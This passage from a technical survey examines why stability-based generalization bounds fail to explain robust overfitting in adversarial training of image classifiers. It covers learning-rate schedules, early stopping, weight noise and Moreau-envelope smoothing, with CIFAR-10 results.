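Most experiments on robust overfitting, including Xiao and colleagues' other runs, use Rice and colleagues' schedule, which cuts the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The table shows how much each phase contributes to the accumulated step size.

| Epochs | Step size | Equivalent epochs at 0.1 | Share of accumulated step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.1 | 100 | 94.8% |
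| 101–150 | 0.01 | 5 | 4.7% |
| 151–200 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

In the bound, the second half of training counts for no more than five and a half extra epochs at the initial learning rate, so the bound rises by only 5.5% after the first rate cut. But robust overfitting appears during this half. In Xiao and colleagues' own runs, robust test accuracy starts to fall around epoch 100. Wang, Liu and Gao report the same for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*. Robust test accuracy rises for 100 epochs, starts to fall at the first cut, and jumps slightly at the second before it stabilizes.

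In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first learning-rate cut. The gap between test and training error was then at most 43.2 points, so growth of 5.5% would have added at most 2.4 points. But test error rose by 8.2 points while training error fell, so the gap grew by more than 8.2 points.

The other bounds match real training runs no better. The next table shows how much each one grows between epochs 100 and 200 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 128.

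| Bound on the distance between two runs | Growth after the first cut |
|---|---|
| Convex loss with jumps of size η, proportional to Σα | 5.5% |
| Kink term for convex nonsmooth losses, proportional to √(Σα²) | 0.25% |
| Convex loss with jumps and a weight decay of 0.0005 | 1.7% |
| Nonconvex loss, if the exponent kΣα is 1 at the first cut | 9% |

The last row needs some explanation. For nonconvex losses, an update at step size α can multiply the distance by 1 + αk. In Xiao and colleagues' analysis k is the smoothness constant β, while in Tian and Mao's it also includes the expansiveness of the attack. With the actual step sizes, the bound grows like e^(kΣα) − 1. A larger k would make it grow more after the cut, but would also make it grow faster before. For the bound to double in the last 100 epochs, it would also have to double about every five and a half epochs late in the first phase.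 Nothing like that happens to the gap before the cut. (Tian and Mao's final bound does not contain the actual step sizes, so the cut does not affect it at all.)

### Can the bounds be rescued?

The usual schedule contradicts none of the theorems, because they give only upper bounds on the generalization gap. The gap could stay far below its bound for 100 epochs and then rise toward it. But the bound hardly changes when robust test accuracy begins to decline, so it cannot explain why the decline begins then.

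The decline at a fixed step size is a better reply because it does not depend on the cut, but it is hard to reconcile with the usual schedule. Summed over 200 epochs, a fixed step size of 0.01 gives the same total as the usual schedule reaches in its first 20 epochs. If overfitting began at a particular total, the usual schedule should cause it by epoch 20. Instead, robust test accuracy under that schedule keeps improving for another 80 epochs.

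The accumulated step size seems to matter in ordinary training. Hardt and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with constant step sizes, and halving the step size roughly halved the generalization gap after the same number of epochs. In adversarial training on the usual schedule, however, the gap grows faster after the step size is divided by ten. This is likely because large steps prevent the network from fitting the hardest training images, and smaller steps let it settle. This agrees with the account of training as a game, in which reducing the step size lets the trainer fit the data more closely.

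The most promising reply is that the constants change during training. Suppose ηₜ is the size of the jumps that actually occur at step t. The proof for convex losses then gives a gap of at most L Σ αₜηₜ, plus the usual term that shrinks with n. For the second half of training to contribute as much to the jump term as the first, the average jump would have to be about 18 times as large after the learning-rate cut. This could happen if the sharpest kinks lie where the network fits a training image almost perfectly, as Xing and colleagues suggest, because the network reaches many of those points only after the cut.

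Xiao and colleagues; Wang, Liu and Gao; and Tian and Mao do not report how these jumps change over a training run. Dong, Xu and colleagues looked for jumps in a real network, but only in a freshly initialized one. *On robust overfitting* (2023) presents evidence of a different change late in training. As robust overfitting develops, it becomes harder to generalize on the perturbed images that the attack produces during training. This difficulty is a property of the images, so it could increase even if the gradient does not jump more.

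If jumps grow because the network fits its training images more closely, the stability account also has to explain that closer fit. It would then be close to the memorization accounts, with jumps as the way memorization harms test performance.

### The assumptions on real networks

Real networks also break most of the conditions in the theorems. The theorems require the constants L, β and L_z to hold for all parameters, but a network multiplies weights from different layers. In a network with one hidden unit and output v·max(0, w·x), the gradient with respect to v is proportional to w·x whenever the unit is active, so it can be arbitrarily large if w is large enough. Finite constants therefore exist only if the weights stay in a bounded region, as weight decay may ensure in practice, and their values depend on the region's size.

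ReLU activations cause a more serious problem. In the same small network, the gradient with respect to w is proportional to v·x when w·x is positive and zero when w·x is negative, so even with the weights fixed, it jumps when a change in the input makes w·x cross zero. L_z must limit how fast this gradient changes with the input, so no finite L_z exists and η = 2L_zε gives no finite bound. Wang, Liu and Gao note that their smoothness assumptions hold for networks with smooth activations such as the sigmoid, and they leave suitable assumptions for ReLU networks to future work. The results on very wide networks that Xiao and colleagues cite may make this problem less severe, but a bound proportional to ε would still require those networks to satisfy some version of the L_z condition.

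For nonconvex losses, the theorems of Xiao and colleagues and of Wang, Liu and Gao also require step sizes that fall as 1/t, whereas Tian and Mao's allows a constant step size of up to 1/β. With batches of 128, the usual schedule still has a step size of 0.1 at update 39,000. The condition in Xiao and colleagues' main theorem, αₜ ≤ 1/(βt), then holds only if β is at most about 0.00026, which would make the loss almost flat. Step sizes that fall as 0.1/t would add up to about 1.1 by the first cut, compared with 3,900 on the usual schedule.

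Momentum is a smaller concern. It adds a fraction of each previous update to the next one, and practitioners often train with it, but Xiao and colleagues' theorems cover only plain SGD. Hardt and colleagues suspected that it might speed up training but reduce stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) gives stability bounds for both common forms, Polyak's and Nesterov's, and obtains the optimal rate of 1/√n for the excess risk with suitable step sizes. Momentum would not remove the mismatch with the usual schedule. The common setting of 0.9 makes the total effect of each gradient about ten times as large both before and after the cut, so the shares in the first table hardly change.

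Finally, the theorems bound a loss that changes gradually with the parameters, whereas most experiments count errors. An arbitrarily small change in the weights can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the error count does not satisfy the condition for any finite L. Tian and Mao make this substitution explicitly. Their theorem assumes a loss with bounded slope, but their experiments measure the share of misclassified images.

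Adversarial loss and robust accuracy can also change by very different amounts. If the probability of the correct class falls from 10% to 0.1% on an image that the network already misclassifies, the cross-entropy rises from 2.3 to 6.9 but the error count stays the same. In a two-class problem, a fall from 51% to 49% raises the cross-entropy by only 0.04 but adds an error. A fair test of the theorems would include the adversarial loss as well as robust accuracy.

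The logistic regression experiment of Hosseini and colleagues avoids most of these problems because its loss is convex and its step size is fixed at 0.03, and the generalization gap grew as the bound predicts. But the loss has a kink only at zero weights, so the experiment hardly tests the role of jumps in the gradient.

### Direct measurements of stability

All these tests measure the generalization gap, but the theorems first bound the distance between two training runs, which is easy to measure. Hardt and colleagues did paired runs of ordinary training on datasets that differed in one example. They recorded the distance between corresponding layers every 100 updates and measured training and test error once per epoch.

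Besides the slow growth of the distance and its close relation to the gap, they found that the networks could separate much faster when the differing example came at the very first step than when it came later. On AlexNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, substituting the example at the end of each epoch led to considerably less separation than substituting it at the beginning.

No one appears to have published this kind of measurement for adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues; Wang, Liu and Gao; and Tian and Mao all infer instability from the generalization gap or from accuracy curves. Without paired runs, we do not know whether neighboring runs separate faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training, or whether they separate faster when robust test accuracy starts to fall.

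Computed certificates cannot yet fill this gap. Abstract gradient training, the method behind *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* and also used to study privacy and data poisoning, gives an upper limit on the effect of changing the data. Measuring the distance between a pair of training runs gives a lower limit on the worst case, since another pair could end up farther apart. A large measured distance would therefore be informative even where a certificate is too loose.

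### An experiment that would settle the question

Repeating Hardt's measurement with an attack in the training loop would be a good start, but the experiment also has to show which updates make the runs diverge. The expected gap equals the average effect of replacing one example, whatever causes that effect. Measuring only how much a network's loss on an image rises when that image is missing from the training set would therefore recover the gap without showing its cause.

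1. Train pairs of networks on datasets that differ in one image, with the same initial weights, batch order and random starting perturbations. As a control, train other pairs on identical datasets after changing the initial weights very slightly, because nonconvex training can amplify any small difference.
2. At regular intervals, take a batch that both datasets share. Let x₁ be the attacked images for the first network, with parameters θ, and x₂ those for the second, with parameters θ′.
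3. Split the difference between the two gradients into a weight part, ∇ℓ(θ; x₁) − ∇ℓ(θ′; x₁), and an attack part, ∇ℓ(θ′; x₁) − ∇ℓ(θ′; x₂). Record how much each part increases or decreases the distance between the networks.
4. Measure the loss of both networks on the same test images, with and without an attack.
5. Repeat this at several radii, including zero, and on schedules with and without a cut.

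Xiao and colleagues use the split in step 3 to prove that the adversarial loss is approximately smooth. Their constant 2L_zε bounds the length of the attack part. Dividing the distance between x₁ and x₂ by the distance between θ and θ′ gives the ratio that Tian and Mao call expansiveness, measured on the pairs of networks that training produces.

The distance between two runs' parameters depends on whether they share a random seed, although the difference between their expected losses does not. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (2021), which defines stability through a model's predictions after the removal of one example, distinguishes between giving both runs the same seed and giving them independent ones. With independent seeds, two networks can end far apart even when their datasets are identical, so using the same seed is better for tracing how a single image separates the runs.

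The replaced images should include both easy and hard ones, a difference that uniform stability ignores. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, uniform stability does not even change when the labels do, so it cannot explain why large networks generalize on real data. The hard images could be those that all sixty ResNet-18 networks in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* misclassified under attack.

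If jumps in the gradient cause robust overfitting, the attack part should account for much of the separation after the first cut, despite the smaller steps. That part should grow with the attack radius, and the two networks' losses should differ much more on attacked test images than on clean ones. If memorization is the cause and jumps play little role, the attack part should stay small, and replacing a hard image should change the network much more than replacing an easy one, mainly after the cut.

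Both causes may contribute, with hard images starting the separation and the attack amplifying it. In that case, training with a smoother attack as strong as sign-PGD would show whether the decline requires that amplification.

The experiment would take a moderate amount of computation. Tian and Mao report that 200 epochs of adversarial training for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 take about 18 hours on two V100 graphics processors. Ten pairs at each of three radii would need 60 runs, or about 2,160 processor-hours on that hardware. The control pairs and the extra gradients for the measurements would add to this total.

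## Early stopping in theory and in practice

When test performance peaks before training ends, the simplest remedy is to keep the parameters from the peak. Xiao and colleagues derive a stopping time from their bound for convex losses. In practice, researchers find the stopping time by testing the network on held-out images as it trains.

### The stopping time that minimizes the bound

For a constant step size, the bounds on the gap and on the optimization error add up to

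excess risk ≤ (Lη + 2L²/n)αT + D²/(αT) + L²α,

where D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters and η limits the jumps in the gradient. The first term grows with T, the second shrinks, and the third stays fixed. The sum is lowest where the first two are equal, which happens at

T* = D / (α√(Lη + 2L²/n)).

The bound is then 2D√(Lη + 2L²/n) + L²α.

In the toy case (L = D = 1, α = 0.01, n = 50,000), T* is about 1,000 steps with jumps (η = 0.01) and about 15,800 without them (η = 0). The bound at T* is 0.21 with jumps and 0.023 without. Ignoring the jumps and training for 15,800 steps when η = 0.01 would give a bound of 1.6. Smaller errors in the stopping time matter much less, since training for twice T* raises the bound only from 0.21 to 0.26.

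The optimization bound holds for some step up to T, but the theorem does not identify which one. The guarantee at T* is therefore only that good parameters have appeared by then. Further training cannot weaken this guarantee, because the run still includes the earlier parameters. This supports saving the best checkpoint, but gives little guidance on when to stop training.

Nobody can compute T* for a real network. D is the distance to a solution that training has not yet reached, and L and η are worst-case constants that may not be finite for ReLU networks. Because D is unknown, one can also choose a value that makes the formula match almost any observed stopping time. For example, the usual CIFAR-10 schedule accumulates a total step size of about 3,900 before its first step-size cut, and the formula gives that total if L = 1, η = 0.01 and D is about 390.

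Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend a validation set of labeled images not used for training. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on them during training by attacking them, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. For a PreActResNet-18, that checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint, which they could identify only from the test set. With 1,000 images, a measured error near 47% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. But all checkpoints are evaluated on the same images, so comparisons between them are more precise.

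### Cyclic learning rates

A cyclic learning rate rises linearly from zero to a peak and then falls linearly back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the step sizes over T steps add up to αT, the same as with a constant step size α, so the bound on the gap is also the same. Xiao and colleagues point out that cyclic schedules usually need fewer steps to converge, which makes both the sum and the bound smaller. In this sense, they regard the cyclic schedule as another form of early stopping.

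An experiment by Rice and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a network with a one-step attack for 50 epochs, on a cyclic learning-rate schedule that peaked at 0.2. It finished with a robust test error of 53.2%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run on the usual schedule (53.7%). The final network underperformed with too few epochs and overfitted with too many, so the length of the cycle is a stopping time that must be chosen in advance.

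The shape of the learning rate schedule does not prevent overfitting. When Rice and colleagues ran PGD training with a 200-epoch learning rate cycle, robust performance improved and then stalled or declined in both the rising and the falling phase, and the best checkpoint came near the end. Stretching the cycle to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse. Their learning rate peaks two fifths of the way through the cycle, so the last tenth of the run contributes only 1.7% of the accumulated step size. The bound hardly grows during that time, so it cannot explain a decline there.

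### A theorem for two-layer networks

The formula for T* assumes a convex loss. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Arora, 2024) obtains similar results for a neural network with one layer of m hidden units, a smooth activation function and two output classes. Training changes only the weights into the hidden units, and the output weights are fixed at ±1/√m. The loss is logistic, and each step of gradient descent uses an attacked version of every training example. The theorem allows any data distribution, any starting weights and any set of perturbations, as long as no input has a norm greater than a constant C.

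The proof relies on the loss being weakly convex, which means that it becomes convex after we add a large enough quadratic term. Each hidden unit's output is multiplied by 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units, so the loss of a wide network has little negative curvature. If the slope of the activation function changes at a rate of at most H, a quadratic with curvature HC²/√m is enough. The same quadratic works for every perturbed input, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the adversarial loss is also weakly convex.

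Now compare two runs whose training sets differ in one example. For a convex loss, the inner product ⟨g − g′, θ − θ′⟩ is never negative. Here it can be slightly negative, so each update can multiply the squared distance by up to about 1 + 2αHC²/√m. Over T steps these factors stay below a fixed constant if

m ≥ H²C⁴α²(T + 1)².

Under that condition, Zhang, Wang and Arora bound the distance between the runs by a constant times

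Cα√T + CαT/n + √(ταT),

where every attack comes within τ of the largest possible loss. The first two terms are those that Xing and colleagues found for convex losses. In the toy case (with C = 1) the first equals 1, and the attack term reaches the same size once τ is 0.01. Training on a smoothed loss removes the first term, but each step then requires solving another min-max problem.

We can also read the width condition as a limit on training time, T + 1 ≤ √m/(HC²α), which Zhang, Wang and Arora describe as early stopping. With H = C = 1 and the toy step size, a network with 10,000 hidden units can train for about 10,000 steps, and doubling the time requires four times as many units. The proof doesn't apply beyond this limit, but test error need not start rising there. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their main CIFAR-10 network, the best robust test error fell from 43.2% to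 41.8%, but the error still rose to 48.8% by the end of training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The gradient of the logistic loss is never longer than C times the loss itself, so examples that the network fits well have little influence on it. This lets Zhang, Wang and Arora prove a stronger result than the usual bound on the gap. If a is C times the bound on the distance, and a is less than 1, then

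expected robust test loss ≤ (expected robust training loss)/(1 − a).

With the proof's constants, a is about 9 in the toy case, so the result does not apply. Taking smaller steps reduces a. With α = 0.00001 and ten million steps, αT is still 100, but a falls to about 0.28 and the test loss is at most 1.4 times the training loss. This would require ten million passes over the data, each with an attack on every image.

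The same inequality limits what the theorem can explain. Robust overfitting raises the ratio of test loss to training loss, and for that ratio to reach five, a must be at least 0.8. The theorem therefore gives conditions that rule out severe robust overfitting, but it does not show that overfitting happens when those conditions fail.

The guarantee for test performance concerns the best iterate, meaning the step with the lowest expected robust test loss. With exact attacks, that loss is at most

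(Δ + C²α/2)/(1 − a),

where Δ is the expected value of the smallest possible sum of a network's robust training loss and 2/(αT) times its squared distance from the starting weights. Longer training makes distant networks less costly but also increases a, so the trade-off is much like the one behind T*.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on where training starts. Suppose a network with a robust training loss of 0.1 lies at distance 1 from the starting weights. With the tiny step size above, Δ is at most 0.12 and the guarantee is about 0.17. If the nearest such network lies at distance 10, the penalty for distance alone is 2, which is worse than the logistic loss of 0.69 from giving both classes equal probability. Zhang, Wang and Arora therefore stress the value of a good starting point, such as a pretrained model. A random starting point is not guaranteed to be near a network with low robust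 training loss.

They also cover SGD that draws a fresh example at every step. The best iterate's expected loss then exceeds that of any chosen network by at most D²/(α(T + 1)) + C²α/2 + τ, where D is that network's distance from initialization. This bound has no stability term, so only the width condition gives a reason to stop early.

### Early stopping against other remedies

Rice and colleagues compared early stopping with five other remedies for overfitting, tuning the strength of each remedy. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Two of the remedies penalize large weights. Cutout hides a random patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The fifth, a semi-supervised method, adds 500,000 images labeled by a standard classifier.

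| Method | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Final standard test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 51.4% or 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The "final" error for early stopping is the error at the checkpoint selected by the validation set, while for the other methods it is an average over the last five epochs. The paper gives two different final errors for the ℓ2 penalty, both well above 46.9%.

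Weak penalties did not remove the overfitting, and strong ones removed it by keeping the network from fitting even the training images, which left training and test error similarly high. Combining early stopping with cutout or mixup gave about the same result as early stopping alone.

The semi-supervised method is the exception. Its final error is no better than that of early stopping, but this is because its error swings between epochs over a range of almost ten points, not because it steadily worsens. The sampling error on 10,000 test images is only about half a point, so the swings are too large to be sampling noise, and good epochs could be selected with a validation set. Combining extra data with early stopping clearly beats early stopping alone.

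Early stopping also changed the ranking of training methods. TRADES, with a reported robust error of 43.4%, had been considered a substantial improvement on PGD training, but its published code stopped training one epoch after the learning-rate cut. When Rice and colleagues also stopped PGD training early, its robust error was 42.3% on the same architecture and against the same attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

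These figures come from PGD, which can miss perturbations that a stronger attack finds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and tested Rice and colleagues' early-stopped networks with it. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, robust accuracy was 53.4% instead of the reported 58%. TRADES dropped to 53.1%, so early-stopped PGD training still performed about as well. Only three of the other 27 CIFAR-10 models tested did better, and at least two of those used extra training data. On CIFAR-100, the early-stopped network's robust accuracy fell much further, from 28.1% to 19.0%.

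The late decline also appears under AutoAttack, the stronger test. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) selects checkpoints by their accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images and then tests them with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy falls from 48.0% at the selected checkpoint to 42.5% at the end of training for a PreActResNet-18, and from 51.8% to 46.8% for a larger network, WRN-34-10.

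Early stopping has since become the standard baseline. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, use it by default and note that most proposed improvements were less effective than early stopping. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, training with BETA, an attack that looks for classification errors directly, does much better than its rivals at the last checkpoint but only about as well when all the methods stop early.

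### What early stopping costs

Holding out 1,000 images removes 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and attacking them once per epoch with ten-step PGD adds roughly 2% to the computation. The network must not train on these images, because robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* uses held-out images to decide how far the weights should move along their recent path, and reaches 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. The same method reaches 41.0% when it uses an equal number of training images instead.

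Choosing the validation attack is harder. PGD is fast enough to run at every epoch, while AutoAttack takes far longer. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) follows a now-common compromise, using PGD on a validation set to decide when to stop training and AutoAttack for the final evaluation.

This can go wrong if a change in training affects the two attacks differently. Pang and colleagues tested a method that cuts the training attack short, usually after fewer than ten steps. In one setting, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 0.4 points, from 53.6% to 53.2%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.5 points, from 48.5% to 46.0%. Clean accuracy rose by four points. Anyone who looked only at clean accuracy and PGD would have preferred the less robust network. Checkpoints from a single run probably differ less in this way, but the best one under PGD may not be the best under AutoAttack.

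Stopping at the robust peak can also lower clean accuracy. In the AutoAttack comparison above, the PreActResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 81.3% at the selected checkpoint and 84.4% at the end of training. For WRN-34-10 the difference was only 0.6 points. In some other settings, stopping early does not reduce clean accuracy. In Rice and colleagues' ℓ2 run on CIFAR-100, clean error rose from 37.5% to 39.9% after the robust peak, so stopping early improved both clean and robust accuracy.

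Early stopping also doesn't raise peak robust accuracy, which depends on other training choices. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. Smaller values made the network learn faster but overfit more, and a weight decay of 0.0005 gave the best robustness even when they cut the learning rate before overfitting began. A comparison of two early-stopped methods can therefore mislead if their weight decay differs.

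### Evidence from the timing of the peak

Early stopping helps whenever test performance peaks before training ends, whatever causes the later decline. If networks memorize ambiguous images late in training, stopping earlier avoids this. If they learn the signal before the noise, the best time to stop is between the two. The success of early stopping is therefore very weak evidence for a stability account. The timing of the peak is more informative, because the accounts can predict different times.

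When the jump term dominates, T* is proportional to 1/√ε, so raising the radius from 2 to 8 brightness levels should halve the stopping time. Xiao and colleagues trained at five radii, which could test this, but they compared how fast accuracy falls rather than when it peaks. An earlier peak at larger radii would also fit the memorization accounts, because a stronger attack makes more images hard to learn.

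The timing of the learning-rate cut provides a sharper test of whether accumulated step size determines when to stop. Rice and colleagues moved the first cut from epoch 100 to epochs 60, 70, 80 and 90. Each run's lowest robust test error was between 46.7% and 47.4%, and all the runs still overfitted within 150 epochs. With the cut at epoch 60, the remaining 90 epochs at a tenth of the rate add only as much step size as nine epochs at the original rate, for a total equivalent to 69 epochs. The run with the usual schedule was still improving at 69 epochs, so if accumulated step size determined when to stop, the run with the early cut should not have overfitted.

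Wang and colleagues saw later peaks with generated images. T* does not predict this delay, since it hardly depends on n. The model of unlearnable images in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* does predict a later peak, because memorizing noise takes longer with more data.

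## Smoothing the loss, the weights and the model

Early stopping leaves the training problem unchanged. If jumps in the gradient cause robust overfitting, removing them should allow training to continue without a decline in robust test accuracy. Several groups have tried to remove them by adding noise, training on a smoother loss, averaging the weights or changing the network's activation functions.

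### Noise in the weights and inputs

Xing and colleagues randomize the weights and the images slightly at every step:

1. Add Gaussian noise to every weight and to every pixel of the training image.
2. Attack the noisy image, using the network with the noisy weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the attacked image, still at the noisy weights.
4. Apply this gradient to the original weights, and project the result back into a ball of fixed radius if it has left it.

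Kinks, such as those at exact fits in linear regression, take up only a thin part of the parameter space, so a randomly shifted point is unlikely to land on or very near one.

In the earlier example with one weight, the slope jumps by 0.4 at θ = 1, so two runs at 0.9999 and 1.0001 move about 0.004 apart in one step. If both runs add the same noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to the weight, the noisy weights lie on opposite sides of the kink only when the noise falls in an interval of length 0.0002, which happens in about 0.8% of steps. In all other steps, the two runs have almost the same gradient. The chance of landing on opposite sides is proportional to the distance between the runs, so on average the kink acts like a smooth bend that changes the expected slope by at most about 16 per unit of distance.

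Let P be the probability that the noisy point lands too close to a kink. For small enough steps, Xing and colleagues bound the expected distance between two runs by a quantity of order

(√P + 1/√n) · α√T + (P + 1/n + Δε) · αT,

where Δε is again the error of the attack. The noise helps only if P is extremely small. In the toy case (α√T = 1 and αT = 100), P = 0.01 gives terms of 0.1 and 1, which is no better than the bound without noise. At P = 1/n, or 0.00002, they fall to about 0.004 and 0.002. More noise makes P smaller, but it also raises the training loss that the theory can guarantee, by an amount proportional to the noise.

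The proof covers linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, all with Gaussian inputs, and holds for typical datasets rather than the worst one. Xing and colleagues also prove a theorem for two-layer networks, but it assumes tiny initial weights, data from a linear model and step sizes that sum to log log n. For n = 50,000 examples, that sum is about 2.4, compared with about 3,900 before the first learning-rate cut on the usual CIFAR-10 schedule.

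In a simulated linear regression, noise hardly changed the mean ratio of the change in the gradient to the change in the weights between consecutive steps, but it lowered the 99.9th percentile from 323 to between 234 and 248. We would expect this if noise mainly prevents rare encounters with kinks in the loss.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a Wide ResNet of small width for 100 epochs and treated data augmentation (random crops and flips) as noise in the inputs. The table gives their results at the end of training.

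| Training | Noise | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | None | 97.2% | 55.5% | 41.7 |
| | Augmentation | 72.5% | 52.7% | 19.8 |
| | Augmentation and weight noise | 69.3% | 54.7% | 14.6 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | None | 75.5% | 37.1% | 38.5 |
| | Augmentation | 50.5% | 36.2% | 14.3 |
| | Augmentation and weight noise | 47.9% | 37.6% | 10.3 |
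| TRADES, ℓ2 | None | 91.4% | 51.6% | 39.9 |
| | Augmentation | 67.6% | 57.0% | 10.6 |
| | Augmentation and weight noise | 65.9% | 61.5% | 4.4 |

Augmentation accounts for most of the reduction in the gap, but crops and flips give the network more varied images to fit, so their effect is poor evidence about kinks. In both kinds of adversarial training, test accuracy stays within three points of its starting value, and the gap shrinks because the network fits its training set less closely.

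Weight noise raises test accuracy by 1.5 to 4.5 points over augmentation alone, and with TRADES most of the reduction in the gap comes from better test accuracy. These are final accuracies, so they do not show whether the noise raised peak accuracy or only reduced a later drop.

### The Moreau envelope

Noise makes encounters with kinks rare. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead replace the adversarial training loss with a smooth function. Write h_S(θ) for the average adversarial loss on the training set S. Its Moreau envelope at a point u is

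M(u) = min over θ of [h_S(θ) + (p/2)‖θ − u‖²].

To compute M(u), we look for weights θ with a low loss, but pay a penalty for moving away from u. The constant p sets the size of the penalty. If θ(u) is the best choice, the gradient of the envelope is p(u − θ(u)), so descending the envelope means moving u toward θ(u). The method repeats two steps:

1. Hold u fixed and run an ordinary training algorithm, such as SGD with attacks, on the penalized loss. Call the result θ.
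2. Move u part of the way to θ, by setting u ← τu + (1 − τ)θ with τ = 1 − αp. Here α is the step size for u.

The final model is u, which is a weighted average of the networks from the first step.

The example with one weight shows how this removes a kink. With p = 1, the best θ is 1 for any u between 0.82 and 1.22, because the penalty is too weak to move θ off the kink. Over that range, the slope of the envelope is u − 1, which rises steadily from −0.18 to 0.22, whereas the slope of the adversarial loss jumps between the same two values. Two runs at 0.9999 and 1.0001 now move slightly closer together. With p = 100, the slope rises over an interval of only 0.004, so the envelope follows the original loss more closely but bends more sharply.

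### Why both steps are stable

The penalized problem is stable because it is strongly convex. If the standard loss is smooth with constant β, its curvature is nowhere below −β. Taking the maximum over perturbations cannot make the curvature more negative, because the kinks it creates all bend upward. The adversarial loss is therefore weakly convex, and adding a penalty with p > β gives a total curvature of at least p − β. Replacing one of the n examples changes the slope of the average loss by at most 2L/n, so it moves the solution by at most

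2L/((p − β)n).

This argument does not assume smoothness, so kinks do not weaken it. It also contains the factor 1/n, because the exact solution depends on the whole training set and not on the order in which SGD visits it.

The averaging step is stable because the envelope is smooth. If the adversarial loss is convex, an averaging step on a shared dataset cannot push two runs apart when α ≤ 1/p. Replacing one example adds at most 2Lα/n per step. With exact inner solutions, this gives

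expected gap ≤ 2L²αT/n,

which is Hardt's bound for a smooth loss, except that α and T now refer to the averaging steps. For some convex problems, no method could do much better. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Smoothed-SGDmax*, an earlier version of this work, prove a matching lower bound for methods that reduce the training loss at a given rate.

Neural networks have nonconvex losses, so two runs can still drift apart during the averaging steps. Xiao and colleagues again let the step sizes fall as 1/t and obtain a bound of order T^q/n with q < 1. The corresponding bound for plain SGD was of order T^q·ε + T^q/n, where ε is the attack radius, so the envelope removes the first term.

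The theorem requires p > β, and β is unknown for real networks. Weight decay strong enough to make the loss strongly convex would pull the solution toward zero. The envelope avoids this pull because u moves with the solution, so the penalty doesn't affect where training ends.

### The price of an exact solution

SGD solves the penalized problem only approximately. If its answer is up to r away from the exact solution, each averaging step can add another 2αpr to the distance between the runs. The bound keeps its order only if r is at most about 1/((p − β)n), ignoring constants. With p = 2 and β = 1, this limit is 0.00002 for CIFAR-10.

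Because of this requirement, kinks in the loss again increase the number of steps needed. For a strongly convex loss with kinks, SGD's guaranteed error after N steps is proportional to 1/√N. Reaching an error of 0.00002 therefore takes about n², or 2.5 billion, steps, the same number as the recipe of many tiny steps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this rate cannot be improved for nonsmooth problems. An older method that smooths each example's loss separately needs far more steps, about n^4.5, and has to store a separate network for each example.

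In practice, they suggest one averaging step per epoch, which takes no more computation than ordinary training. With batches of 128, an epoch has about 390 updates, which gives a guaranteed error of about 0.05, or 2,500 times too large. SGD's answer may be more accurate than its guarantee, but the proof of stability does not cover the algorithm as people would run it. The inexact solution can still carry any instability that kinks cause in SGD.

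Zhang, Wang and Arora prove a sharper result for two-layer networks. The loss of a wide network has little negative curvature, so a small penalty is enough. With 10,000 hidden units and their other constants set to 1, p only has to exceed 0.01. They can also use a constant step size. With exact inner solutions, the distance between two runs is at most of order CαT/n, without the term Cα√T that appears for ordinary adversarial training.

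If a is less than 1, their theorem bounds the ratio of robust test loss to robust training loss by 1/(1 − a). In the toy case, a was about 9 for ordinary adversarial training, so the bound did not apply. With the envelope and 10,000 hidden units, a is about 0.72, so the robust test loss is at most 3.6 times the robust training loss.

With p = 1, SGD would again have to be very accurate, bringing the penalized loss within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its minimum for the error to add no more than αT/n. When Zhang, Wang and Arora choose the step size and penalty that give the best guarantee on test loss, the guarantee has the same order with and without the envelope. In both cases it approaches 1.1 times the loss of a good nearby network at a rate of 1/√T, for at most about n² steps.

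### Results on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues' envelope method removed the drop in robust test accuracy late in training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, using the usual 200-epoch schedule.

The next table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. "Adversarial loss" means ordinary PGD training, while TRADES adds a penalty if the attack changes the network's predictions. The extra data are pseudo-labeled images, seven for every three original ones.

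| Training algorithm | Adversarial loss | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80% | 51.91% |
| Envelope method | 51.66% | 55.23% |
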